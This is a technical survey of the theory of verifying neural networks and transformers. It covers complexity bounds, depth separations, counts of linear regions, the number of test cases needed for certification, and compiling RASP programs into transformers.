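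The table compares three ways of describing a star-free language.

| Description | Shortest accepted input, at worst | Deciding whether it accepts anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| finite automaton | linear in its size | linear time |
| temporal-logic formula | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| unique-hard attention transformer | doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |

All three can describe every star-free language, so expressive power can't explain the differences in the last column. Those differences come from succinctness, or how short a description each formalism allows. If an automaton accepts anything, it accepts some string shorter than its number of states. An automaton equivalent to the transformer above therefore has at least about 2^(2^n) states, too many to build, and an equivalent temporal-logic formula is exponentially larger than the transformer. But every temporal-logic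 formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

Fixed-precision recurrent networks are more expressive than unique-hard attention transformers because they can recognise parity, which the transformers cannot. But the transformers can be more succinct. For some of them, every equivalent recurrent network is at least exponentially larger.

### What a limit on input length changes

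Deployed models have a maximum input length. If the context window holds a million tokens, inputs of 10⁷⁷ symbols are irrelevant, and satisfiability is decidable because there are only finitely many inputs to try. The undecidability theorems rule out a general method that covers inputs of every length, but they don't rule out a complete verifier for a model with a fixed window.

Sälzer and colleagues showed that, for classes that include the transformers in their tiling proof, the bounded problem is NP-complete if the length limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. The binary version is harder because a short binary number can allow a very long input, as with repeated ReLU blocks. For a model with billions of weights and a window of a million tokens, the unary version is the better guide, since the window has fewer tokens than the model has weights.

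In that version, any fault can again be proved with an input short enough to fit in the window. Proving that there is no fault is still coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. There are also still far too many inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^5,000,000 different inputs of a million tokens.

Fairly large counters also fit in such a window. A full 15-bit count, from 0 to 32,767, takes 557,056 symbols, so a model could behave correctly on every input except those that contain one. Random testing would essentially never find the fault. An attacker has simpler ways to hide a fault, but a complete verifier has to handle this case too.

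Limiting the length of each input does not always limit the whole system, because an agent that saves notes and reads them back in later calls can carry out a computation much longer than its context window. Determining what such an agent might eventually do is closer to the unbounded problem.

### Models that cannot hold large counters

Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their hardness proof needs transformers with large counters, and they call for research on subclasses that cannot hold such counters. Their paper contains one example. In the counter construction, every head looks only at earlier positions and chooses the most recent match. If every head instead chooses the earliest match, it always finds the first # in the string, so it cannot compare each number with the one just before it. The problem then drops to NEXPTIME, because the equivalent temporal-logic formula needs only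 the temporal operator "at some earlier point". Satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete, but the formula can still be exponentially larger than the transformer. The same bound holds if every head looks only at later positions and chooses the last match.

Rounding can also limit counters. Sälzer and colleagues studied encoders with fixed-width arithmetic, softmax or averaging-hard attention, and periodic positional encodings. They proved that satisfiability for these encoders is in NEXPTIME, because an encoder that accepts at least one input also accepts one of at most exponential length. With a fixed number of bits, attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long input contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the answer. The stretch's length must be a multiple of the period so that later tokens keep their positional encodings.

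With arbitrary positional encodings, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness proof requires the model to reject inputs above an exponentially large length, which the positional encoding can help it do. These bounds are compatible with the EXPSPACE result because the encoders have no masks or tie-breaking rules that would let a head select the most recent match.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar bound for softmax transformers that round all numbers, including those inside attention, to a fixed precision. If such a transformer accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model. Some models need inputs that long, since a one-layer model with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. A verifier can guess an input within the bound and run the model on it, so satisfiability is also in NEXPTIME here.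 The EXPSPACE-hardness proof therefore does not carry over to softmax attention, the form real models use, at least when every number is rounded.

These transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP₊, a restricted version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them. A C-RASP₊ program can check that there are at least 1,000 a's, but not that there are more a's than b's. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that satisfiability for C-RASP₊ programs is only NP-complete. The counts never go down, so each comparison with a fixed threshold changes between true and false at most twice as the program reads its input. The input therefore splits into a small number of stretches in which no comparison changes.

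They also proved that every satisfiable C-RASP₊ program accepts some string with a short compressed description, in which "a billion a's" takes only a few symbols. So a fault can have a short description even if the input that triggers it is exponentially long. The NP bound extends to all of C-RASP if string length is limited and the limit is written in unary, because an algorithm can then convert any C-RASP program in polynomial time into a C-RASP₊ program that accepts the same strings up to that length.

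The NP-completeness result is about programs, but a verifier usually starts from a transformer's weights. The translation by Yang and colleagues from fixed-precision transformers to C-RASP₊ can make the description exponentially larger, and they leave open whether a polynomial translation exists. Without one, the best bound for these transformers remains NEXPTIME.

Some C-RASP programs can be verified automatically, even though the general problem is undecidable. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, where each count becomes a variable that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. An existing model checker then tries to prove the required property for inputs of every length. Finding a program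 from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. But these programs did not come from trained transformers, and there is no practical way to extract such a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

It is also unclear how often training produces the large counters that make verification so hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn very succinct solutions.

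## Depth-separation theorems and the cost of verification

A depth separation theorem identifies a function that a small deep network computes but that every shallower network needs far more units, often exponentially many, to compute or even approximate. Such theorems suggest that depth could increase the computation needed for verification, because a deep network can have too many linear pieces for a verifier to check one by one and no shallow equivalent small enough to check instead. However, a network with a huge number of pieces can still have a very short proof of safety.

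### A sawtooth from twenty units

The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. It starts from the tent map, which takes two ReLU units:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to ½, only the first term contributes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. From x = ½ to x = 1, the output is 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0.

The output of the tent map then becomes the input to a second copy. As x goes from 0 to ½, this input rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the input falls back to 0 and the output traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces, using 2k units in k hidden layers.

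In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a single point, so n units produce at most n + 1 pieces. The sawtooth has 2ᵏ pieces and therefore needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units in one hidden layer. For k = 10, that is 1,023 units against 20 in the deep network, and for k = 30 it is more than a billion against 60. A second hidden layer can greatly reduce the number of units needed, because each of its units can switch once inside every piece that the first layer made. Two layers of 31 units each can produce up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces. Telgarsky's earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), explains that adding two piecewise functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers.

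Shallow networks need many units even to approximate the sawtooth. A function with few linear pieces rarely crosses the height ½, so over most of the teeth it stays on one side of ½ while the sawtooth goes both above and below. Telgarsky proves that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units approximates to within 1/64 on average. With k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 units, and no network with at most ten layers and 1,024 units approximates it that closely.

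Telgarsky compares this theorem to the depth hierarchies of circuit complexity, such as Håstad's proof that shallow circuits cannot even approximate parity unless they are exponentially large. But the sawtooth is trivial for a Boolean circuit to compute. At the input i/2ᵏ, where i is a whole number, its value is the last binary digit of i, which is 1 if i is odd and 0 if i is even. A circuit that receives i as separate bits can output that digit directly. The task is hard for a shallow ReLU network only because the network receives all k digits as one real number.

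### Why stronger separations are hard to prove

In 2016, Eldan and Shamir proved a separation that relies on inputs with many coordinates rather than on packing digits into one number. Their function depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with polynomially many units. Roughly, the first layer approximates the squares of the coordinates, which add up to the squared distance, and the second computes the required function of that sum. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, however large the weights are.

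Nobody has proved a similar result for two larger constant depths, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explains why. The paper counts the output layer, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers. It proves that if a polynomial-size ReLU network of some constant depth can approximate a function that no polynomial-size network of depth k can, where k is at least 4, then threshold circuits of depth k − 2 are weaker than threshold circuits of some larger constant depth.

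| ReLU depth to be proved too small | What the proof would require |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | no known circuit breakthrough, but a new kind of function |
| 4 | a separation for threshold circuits of depth 2 with arbitrarily large weights |
| 5 | a separation for threshold circuits of depth 3 |
| 6 or more | a separation at depth 4 or more, where the natural-proofs barrier applies |

The known depth separations for continuous inputs use functions of the distance from the origin or of a single coordinate. Vardi and Shamir show that for such functions, no constant depth is more powerful than depth 3, so separating depth 3 from larger constant depths requires a new kind of function. Telgarsky's theorem avoids this barrier by comparing constant depth with a depth that grows.

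The proof of the barrier replaces a network of depth k, whose weights may be very large, with an approximately equivalent network of depth 3k + 3 whose weights are at most polynomially large. Most layers of the new network implement a threshold circuit. If a shallower threshold circuit could always compute the same function, the original network would also have a shallower equivalent. So a function that needs a deep network gives rise to a threshold circuit that cannot be made shallow. The argument covers plain ReLU networks with any weights, under mild assumptions about the inputs and the function.

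Nobody can currently rule out that every polynomial-size network of large constant depth has a polynomial-size equivalent with three hidden layers, where "equivalent" means close on average over the inputs. Even if these equivalents exist, they would be of limited use to a verifier. Nobody knows how to find them, and a proof about the shallow network would leave open whether the original fails on a few rare inputs.

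### Depth in transformers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on multi-layer transformer decoders that does not rely on an unproven conjecture. In its task, the prompt contains L lookup tables, and the result of each lookup is part of the key for the next. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve this task with a number of parameters that grows like a power of log n, where n is the prompt length. If the decoder has only L layers, its width must grow like a fixed power of n.

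The proof places the table needed last at the start of the prompt. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model processes that table without any information about the question or the earlier lookups. An encoder has no such restriction and can solve the task with about log L layers. A similar lower bound for encoders would imply new circuit lower bounds, which Kolaitis and Sengupta say would be a technical breakthrough.

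The theorem has little relevance to models of realistic size. It excludes L-layer models only if the product of their head count, head dimension and bits of precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the input length in tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06, and every real model exceeds it.

Reasoning tokens can replace layers when the task is to apply a function repeatedly. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that a one-layer transformer with hard attention needs exactly t reasoning tokens to apply a function t times in a row, once the input is long enough, and that extra attention heads don't reduce this number. Replacing layers with tokens doesn't make verification easier, because unrolling the t passes makes the network deep again.

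Two recent papers find that adding a second layer can greatly reduce the resources a transformer needs for some tasks. For depth-first search on a graph with N nodes, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a single attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to the output position, while two layers can do it with about N log N bits each. *InfoFlow* (2026) gives a family of functions that a two-layer transformer can approximate to within ε using about 1/ε parameters, while a one-layer transformer needs 1/ε raised to a power that grows with input length.

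In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove a depth separation that covers every number of layers and holds for a single model at all input lengths. They show that the equivalence between C-RASP programs and transformers that round outside attention preserves depth, so k nested levels of counting correspond to k layers. They then consider strings of alternating runs of a's and b's, such as "aabbba", which has three runs. A k-layer transformer can recognise the strings that start with a and have exactly k + 2 runs, but not those with k + 3.

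The proof treats a string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. A condition such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's" holds on one side of a straight line. A program contains only finitely many such conditions, so some large rectangle on the grid lies entirely on one side of each line. Within that rectangle, each of the innermost conditions is always true or always false, so the proof can replace it with a constant. This removes one level of counting. Repeating the step leaves a program with a single level, which can detect almost nothing about the order of the letters and so cannot tell the remaining strings apart.

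Training results matched the prediction closely for five and eight runs. With five runs, two-layer models reached 51 percent accuracy and three-layer models reached 100 percent. With eight runs, for which the theory requires six layers, five-layer models reached 75 percent and six-layer models reached 95 percent. But with twelve runs, ten-layer models reached only 62 percent, although suitable weights exist.

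Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a model with 32 layers can simulate any finite automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols, and that one with 80 layers can do so on strings of up to about 440,000. Under standard conjectures, achieving this by adding width instead of depth would require the width to grow faster than any power of the input length.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can detect a connection between two nodes of a graph if they are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, but no further. Trained two-layer models were more than 99 percent accurate for pairs less than nine steps apart and unreliable for pairs more than nine steps apart. Three-layer models had the same kind of limit at 27 steps. The proof assumes nonnegative weights, but models trained without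 this constraint had the same limit. Unlike most expressivity bounds, this one applies to a network of a definite size, so it could support a certificate that a particular small model cannot do a task.

Limiting a transformer's depth reduces what it can compute but doesn't make it verifiable in the worst case, since satisfiability for C-RASP transformers is already undecidable with two layers.

### Many pieces, short proofs

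The sawtooth is a worst case for a verifier that splits on whether each unit is on or off. In each copy of the tent map, the unit max(0, x) never switches, because its input is never negative, but the other unit switches at ½. With k copies, each of the 2ᵏ on/off combinations occurs for some input. A verifier that solves one linear program per combination must therefore solve more than a billion for 30 copies. Flattening the network first doesn't help, since the flat version has more than a billion units.

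Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, if they have many inputs. The hardness comes from depth only when the number of inputs is fixed.

A large number of pieces also doesn't rule out a short proof. Suppose the specification requires the sawtooth's output to stay between 0 and 1 whenever its input does. For one tent map, the output is 2x if x is between 0 and ½, and 2 − 2x if x is between ½ and 1. In both cases, the output is between 0 and 1. Each copy therefore passes the next one a number between 0 and 1, so the same argument applies to every copy. The proof for 30 copies uses this two-line argument 30 times, although the network has over a billion pieces.

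A verifier that ignores this structure can produce very loose bounds. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network's output, computes a range for each unit separately. For an input in [0, 1], max(0, x) lies in [0, 1] and max(0, x − ½) lies in [0, ½]. Combining the worst ends of these ranges gives a lower bound of 2·0 − 4·½ = −2 and an upper bound of 2·1 − 4·0 = 2. No input produces either extreme, because both units reach their maximums at x = 1. The next copy then starts from the range [−2, 2], and the error grows.

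| Copies of the tent map | True range of the output | Range from interval arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−6, 4] |
| 3 | [0, 1] | [−14, 8] |
| 10 | [0, 1] | [−2046, 1024] |

The short proof depends on knowing that [0, 1] is the right range to carry from one layer to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this property also allows tent maps to be stacked, so whoever builds a sawtooth already knows the fact the proof needs. For a trained network, a verifier has to search for such a fact, and because deep networks with one input are NP-hard to verify, no efficient search can succeed for all of them unless P = NP.

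### How many pieces trained networks have

In experiments, trained networks have far fewer linear pieces than the sawtooth construction. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the linear pieces along straight lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of units and stayed within a small constant factor of that number throughout training, while the theoretical maximum is exponential. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they counted the pieces in two-dimensional slices and found about half the square of the number of units. For three layers of 20 units, this is about 1,800 pieces, whereas 60 units have 2⁶⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The counts remained low even when the networks had to memorise random labels,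 where more pieces would have helped.

They also proved that, under reasonable conditions, networks with random weights have few pieces on average. A unit creates many pieces only if its input crosses the switching point many times. This requires either very steep slopes or weights that fit together precisely, and random weights are unlikely to produce either. The sawtooth has both, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. Halving the height of each tent destroys even more, because each copy then uses only the rising half of the next. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the whole stack then collapses to a single tent with two pieces, however many copies it has. It also shows that the advantage of depth for the sawtooth disappears if a network's size is measured by a norm of the weights instead of the number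 of units.

These findings make depth much less of a concern, but not the number of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of pieces doesn't depend on depth, and it is roughly the number of pieces in a network with one hidden layer and the same number of units. Even for a small image, that is far too many pieces to check one by one. The pieces are also small. In the digit experiments, the distance from a typical input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. If this holds for larger networks, a robustness specification for a network with a million units has to cover many pieces even if it allows only tiny changes to the input.

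*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) found that a network's linear pieces move late in training and become much denser near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, than away from it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which a sudden drop in the number of pieces late in training coincided with better resistance to adversarial inputs. It also cites a study of reinforcement-learning networks in which the density of pieces fell during training. These changes should make it easier to verify robustness around typical examples, but they help less with specifications that cover a whole region of inputs, since such a region may include the boundary, where the pieces are dense.

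*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) compares the estimated number of pieces with the theoretical maximum. At a width of 128 units, increasing the depth from 2 to 4 raised the estimate from about 4,400 to 7,100, while the maximum rose from 66 million to 4.4 quadrillion. All these measurements concern fairly small ReLU networks. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of pieces for an idealised transformer, and the construction behind its lower bound folds the input space much as the sawtooth does. Such bounds concern the best possible choice of weights, which training may never reach.

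Counting a network's pieces to decide whether to attempt a proof is also hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that an exact count is #P-hard with one hidden layer, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a SAT formula. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard, because a network that outputs 0 everywhere except near the solutions of a formula has a single piece exactly when the formula has no solution. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of pieces of such networks even to within an exponential factor.

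Published counts of linear regions are also hard to compare. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, and one small network in their paper has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. Seven is the number of on/off patterns that inputs can produce across the network's units, which is the relevant count for a verifier that splits on each unit's state.

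## How many test cases it takes to certify a network

The verification methods above all read a network's weights, but a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. If the input has n bits, the customer can prove the model correct by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Fewer tests are enough only if the customer already knows something about which functions the model might compute. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves that if the network might be even one gate larger than the customer assumes, the number of tests needed can jump from a polynomial in n to all 2ⁿ.

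### Certificate size

Suppose a tester knows that a model computes some function in a class H and wants to prove that it computes a particular function f. A certificate for f is a set of inputs, labelled with f's outputs, such that f is the only function in H that matches all the labels. The certificate size of f is the number of inputs in its smallest certificate.

For example, let H contain the functions "at least k of the ten inputs are 1", for k from 1 to 10. Two examples certify "at least five": an input with four 1s, labelled 0, and an input with five 1s, labelled 1. Now add to H the 1,024 functions that differ from "at least five" on exactly one input, one function for each possible input. Each example can rule out only one of these added functions, so the certificate size rises from 2 to 1,024.

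The same argument works in general. If H contains N functions that each differ from f somewhere, and no two of them differ from f on the same input, then every certificate for f has at least N examples.

Learning theorists have studied certificates since the 1990s, because the smallest certificate for f is also the smallest set of examples from which a student who knows H can identify f. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some polynomial-size formulas built only from AND and OR need exponentially many examples. Lee, Servedio and Wan studied the average over a class instead in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, because the worst case is exponential for many classes of interest. The new theorems are stronger than a worst-case bound, since they apply to every function in the smaller class.

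A certificate consists of the best possible test cases, and random ones can be far less effective. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore et al., 2025) compares the functions "a ≥ b" and "a > b" for two m-bit numbers. A single threshold gate can compute either function. One test case with a = b tells them apart, but the chance that two random 32-bit numbers are equal is only about 1 in 4.3 billion.

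### One extra gate or one extra head

Adding one gate to any threshold circuit with s gates and depth at least two can make its output wrong on any single chosen n-bit input. If that input is 101, for example, the new gate tests whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2, which is true only for 101. The gate feeds into the output gate with a weight larger than all the other weights combined, so it can force the wrong output on that input. On every other input it outputs 0 and changes nothing. It reads the inputs directly, so the circuit gets no deeper.

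Each of the 2ⁿ patterns gives a near-copy that is wrong on a different input. Every function that s gates can compute therefore has a certificate size of 2ⁿ against circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates. This argument needs no unproven assumption, unlike the earlier one from pseudorandom functions in TC0, which depends on cryptographic assumptions.

In circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the near-copies need two more gates and one more layer, if negated inputs are free. In circuits whose gates have two inputs, detecting a long pattern takes many gates, so allowing k extra gates gives a lower bound of about 2^(k/4) test cases, up to a maximum of 2ⁿ.

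For transformers with averaging-hard attention and a fixed input length, one extra attention head in the last layer and six extra coordinates in the vector at each position are enough to override the original answer on inputs that match a given pattern. Four of the coordinates record whether the token at that position matches the pattern. The new head gives mismatches a score of 2 and matches a score of 1, so if there is any mismatch, it attends only to mismatches and returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1. The other two coordinates each carry this bit to the output, where a 1 triggers the override. The construction uses two copies because the transformer's numbers have a maximum size, and subtracting that maximum only once from an equally large output would leave 0, which counts as "accept". The theorem does not cover softmax attention.

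### Why some functions still have short certificates

Every finite class H contains at least one function with a certificate of at most log₂|H| examples, rounded up. We can find one by choosing an input on which the functions in H disagree, keeping the smaller of the group that outputs 0 and the group that outputs 1, and repeating until one function is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, and the chosen inputs are the last function's certificate. Polynomial-size threshold circuits on n inputs compute at most 2^poly(n) functions, so at least one of those functions has a polynomial-size certificate.

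This is also true of the class with s + 1 gates. It is consistent with the lower bound, which covers only the functions that s gates can compute. So any function with a short certificate in the larger class must need all s + 1 gates.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give an explicit example, the function that accepts an input if exactly one bit is 1 or all n bits are. A circuit with two gates can compute it. The function's smallest certificate against two-gate circuits consists of all inputs with zero, one, two, n − 1 or n ones.

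| Input bits | Certificate size against two gates | Certificate size against three gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 232 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,152 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A tester can use the smaller numbers only if they know that the network has no spare capacity, and trained networks usually have a lot.

Engineers who test finite-state machines have long had the same difficulty. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite set of tests is enough without an assumption about the machine, because it could behave correctly for as long as the longest test and then fail. Engineers usually assume a maximum number of states, but the number of tests then grows exponentially with the number of extra states they allow. The paper instead assumes that every state is within a few steps of a state that the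 tester knows how to reach. It proves that two standard test methods catch every fault under this assumption, even if the machine has exponentially many extra states. A tester of neural networks would need a similarly believable assumption about where faults can be.

### Inputs of any length

If inputs can have any length, the tester also has to decide how long the test strings should be. Yang and colleagues point out that the undecidability result for C-RASP programs implies that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a program's size. For C-RASP₊ programs, exponential length is enough.

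Testing every string up to an exponential length takes a doubly exponential number of tests. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced this to a single exponential by showing that strings with short compressed descriptions are enough. Their bound also helps explain which tasks transformers generalise on. A program for "an even number of a's, and at most k of them" has size polynomial in k, so the bound is exponential in k. A program for "more than k a's" only has to store k, which takes about log k bits, so the bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer strings much better on counting tasks like the second.

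### Allowing some mistakes

A tester may not need exact correctness, but allowing a fixed number of mistakes barely reduces the number of examples needed. Fixing the values of t of the n input bits defines a block of 2^(n−t) inputs, and an extra gate can make the network wrong on at least half of them. If half a block is more than the permitted number of mistakes, the certificate needs an example from each of the 2ᵗ blocks. With 100 input bits and a million permitted mistakes, t can be 79, so the certificate needs at least 6 × 10²³ examples.

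Certifying a network to within a fixed error rate ε takes only about log|H|/ε examples, which is polynomial for the circuits and transformers in these theorems. But an error rate of 0.1 percent on 100-bit inputs still allows about 10²⁷ mistakes.

Estimating the error rate of one finished network takes even fewer examples, because the tester does not have to rule out the other networks in the class. If the network fails on at least 0.1 percent of inputs, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 random tests. Passing gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

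Random tests also provide little information about rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a failure is much rarer than one in n, n samples will almost always contain no failures, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test set. Its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time when it used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000.

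*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine successive events, each with probability 1/10, together have a probability of 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu tested it on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations. Such estimates are useful for deciding how much risk to accept, but they can't certify that a failure never happens.

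### Transformers that recognise correct sums

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tested whether ordinary training produces networks with rare, scattered errors. They trained transformers to check whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. The models had four layers and about 205,000 parameters, and they also learned to predict the correct sum bits and carries.

For each pair of numbers, the data contained the correct sum and every version of it with one wrong bit. A quarter of all pairs were reserved for a final test. Before that test, each model had to pass two fixed checks without error, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. At 10 bits, the two checks contained 480,000 examples in total. The final test covered 150 models at each length.

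| Bits per number | Examples in the final test | Models with errors | Median number of errors in those models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

Most models made no errors even on the final test, but the proportion with errors rose to 29 percent at 12 bits. The median faulty 12-bit model was wrong on only about one example in 3.8 million.

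At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same example, so exposing all ten takes at least ten examples. Ten well-chosen examples are enough, but choosing them requires knowing where the errors are. A tester who samples uniformly from the final test set needs 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7 percent of the set, for a 95 percent chance of catching all ten models. This number is so high mainly because one model made only one error, and finding that error alone with 95 percent probability takes 95 percent of the set.

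The lack of overlap at 10 bits is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the ten models made only 72 errors in total. If these had fallen at random among 3.1 million examples, the chance of any two coinciding would have been less than one in a thousand. At 12 bits, some models shared errors, and 40 examples are enough to expose all 44. The errors at 10 bits also clustered, with 65 of the 72 in the third of the test set that contains only correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits wrong. A tester who knew this could search more efficiently, but one of the faulty 12-bit models had no errors in the corresponding part of its test set.

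The experiment shows that a model can pass hundreds of thousands of tests on a simple, exactly specified task and still be wrong, though it doesn't establish that trained models need exponentially many tests.

### Reading the weights

The lower bounds apply only to testers who see nothing but examples. A tester who has the weights can try to prove the network correct directly, or at least look for signs of a fault.

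*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs that are 0 or 1. Its algorithm checks whether such a network always outputs 0. It samples a few input units and hidden units at random, reads the weights between them, and analyses the small network they form. The number of weights it reads does not depend on the size of the full network. For some faulty networks, this detects the fault with high probability, while testing on random inputs would take an exponential number of tests.

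However, the algorithm only has to reject a network if repairing it would mean changing more than a fixed fraction of the weights. A fault that depends on a single hidden unit can be repaired by setting that unit's output weight to 0. The algorithm may therefore pass the kind of near-copy that makes testing by examples hard.

### Whether training avoids the near-copies

The lower bounds allow for every function a network could compute, including many that training may never produce. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, find that networks trained by gradient descent are strongly biased towards functions with short descriptions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data, and that they tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when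 one part of the input changes.

A preference for short descriptions should make near-copies less likely, because a near-copy has to store its pattern. A preference for outputs that rarely change offers much less protection, because changing the answer on one input in 2ⁿ hardly affects how often the output changes. A preference for simplicity can also lead training away from the right answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which transformers' strong preference for simple functions makes them fail to learn from some noisy data sets.

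Knowing the exact training method can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. György and colleagues prove that for any function a single threshold gate can compute on d bits, a maximum-margin learner can recover the function exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 training examples. Such a learner places the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the examples. For comparing two 32-bit numbers, d is 64, so at most 130 examples are needed. The examples must be chosen for the particular learner, and György and colleagues expect the same set to work very poorly for a multi-layer network.

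*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for binary addition. The training examples are small local rules, such as how to combine two bits or pass on a carry. The trained networks apply these rules repeatedly and round the result after each step. With high probability, 40 training examples are enough for the networks to add two 10-bit numbers exactly. But the proof is for a large ensemble of two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and someone must break the algorithm into rules before training.

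## Transformers compiled from programs

A compiler can turn a program into a transformer's weights without any training. If the compiler is correct, anything proved about the program is also true of the network. This avoids the hardness results of the earlier sections, since nobody has to analyse unfamiliar weights, but it works only for tasks that a person can program.

### Counting letters with one attention head

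*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input token. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, like a feedforward step. The operation `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks the pairs that pass a test, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Together, these two operations describe an attention head. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

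This program counts how often each letter of a word occurs:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same)
```

For "hello", the program returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs. The operation `selector_width` counts the marked positions. An attention head can only average, so the transformer computes the count from an average. Every input begins with a start marker, and each position attends equally to the marker and to all copies of its own letter. The value is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so if a letter occurs w times, the average is x = 1/(1 + w). The feedforward step then recovers the count as 1/x − 1.

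| Letter | Attends to | Output of the head | After the feedforward step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h | marker, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | marker, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l (both times) | marker, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | marker, o | 1/2 | 1 |

A RASP program also gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a task needs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best model exceeded 99.5 percent accuracy on all but one. Reversing a string takes two layers, one to find the string's length and one to fetch the token from the opposite end. With only one layer, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent.

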